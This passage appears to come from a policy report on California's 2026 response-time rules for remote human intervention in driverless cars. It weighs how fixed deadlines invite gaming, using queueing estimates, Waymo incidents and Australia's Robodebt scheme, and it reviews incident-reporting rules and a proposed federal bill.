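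California has set time limits for human intervention in driverless cars. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires companies to staff an emergency line that an operator answers within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. Officials near a car must be able to reach an operator through its voice link just as quickly. If an official declares an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. These rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

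The state has also made the limits easier to enforce. Under the old regulations, the Department of Motor Vehicles could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In April, the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new regulations that let the department restrict a company's fleet size, hours or area instead.

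### Should rules set a number?

A fixed limit on response time is easy for outsiders to check. A dispatcher with a stopwatch can tell whether Waymo answered within 30 seconds, but would need an expert study to tell whether its oversight was "effective". A limit also makes companies pay for spare capacity that they might otherwise cut.

The cost can be modest. During the blackout, the city's dispatchers made about six calls an hour. If each call takes five minutes to handle, two dedicated staff would answer an estimated 91% of them within 30 seconds, and three would answer 99%, based on the Erlang C formula. The statute has no exception for the remaining 1%. But no team of a fixed size can guarantee to answer every call in time when calls arrive at random, so regulators will have to decide how many late answers to tolerate.

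A more serious objection is that time limits tend to cover the step that is easiest to time. An operator can pick up in ten seconds and then put the caller on hold. Answering promptly also doesn't provide a field crew, which the ambulance delayed in the blackout needed. Likewise, the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not the cars' departure.

On 4 July 2026, three days after the limits took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock in San Francisco's only parking area for the fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Waymo said several cars' batteries had died in the traffic. Even an operator who answered the phone immediately could not have driven those cars away.

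Time limits can also make reviews worse. In the queueing example, with six reviewers and 33 cases an hour, 47% of cases waited more than ten minutes. If reviewers spent eight minutes on each case instead of ten, only 5% would wait that long, and the average wait would fall from almost 16 minutes to two. A manager can therefore nearly meet a ten-minute limit without hiring anyone, by getting reviewers to look a little less carefully. Detecting the decline in review quality would require a measure such as seeded errors, because response times would show only an improvement.

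Targets had this effect in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax and welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under policies and performance targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. A deadline creates a similar temptation to close a case without solving it.

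No single deadline can suit every system. Thirty seconds would have been too slow to prevent Knight's first losses and is needlessly fast for a money-laundering alert. European trading rules avoid the problem by setting a deadline for the software's alerts but not for the staff who receive them, so the slowest part of the process has no time limit. A better rule would make each company state the intervention window for every kind of urgent case and report the share of cases it acts on in time. Companies would be tempted to choose generous windows, so a regulator would need the power to check them against past incidents.

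California has partly dealt with the objection about outcomes by requiring companies to report immobilised cars. Each report must state how many minutes the car was stopped, what staff tried, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same fleet had stopped at the same time. A company can't improve those figures just by answering calls. But a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. Nearly all the stops that Waymo logged in the December blackout ended with the car leaving by itself, so they would not count, even if the car had blocked a junction for twenty minutes while waiting for a reply.

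San Francisco's mayor wants companies to prove they are ready through "testing and exercises" before they deploy cars, EVwire reports. These tests would reveal some failures before an emergency, which a response-time limit can't do. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a federal bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require emergency response plans and a 24-hour hotline, and would have the national road safety regulator write emergency standards. As announced, the bill includes no extra money for public safety agencies, whose staff would need training to work with the companies.
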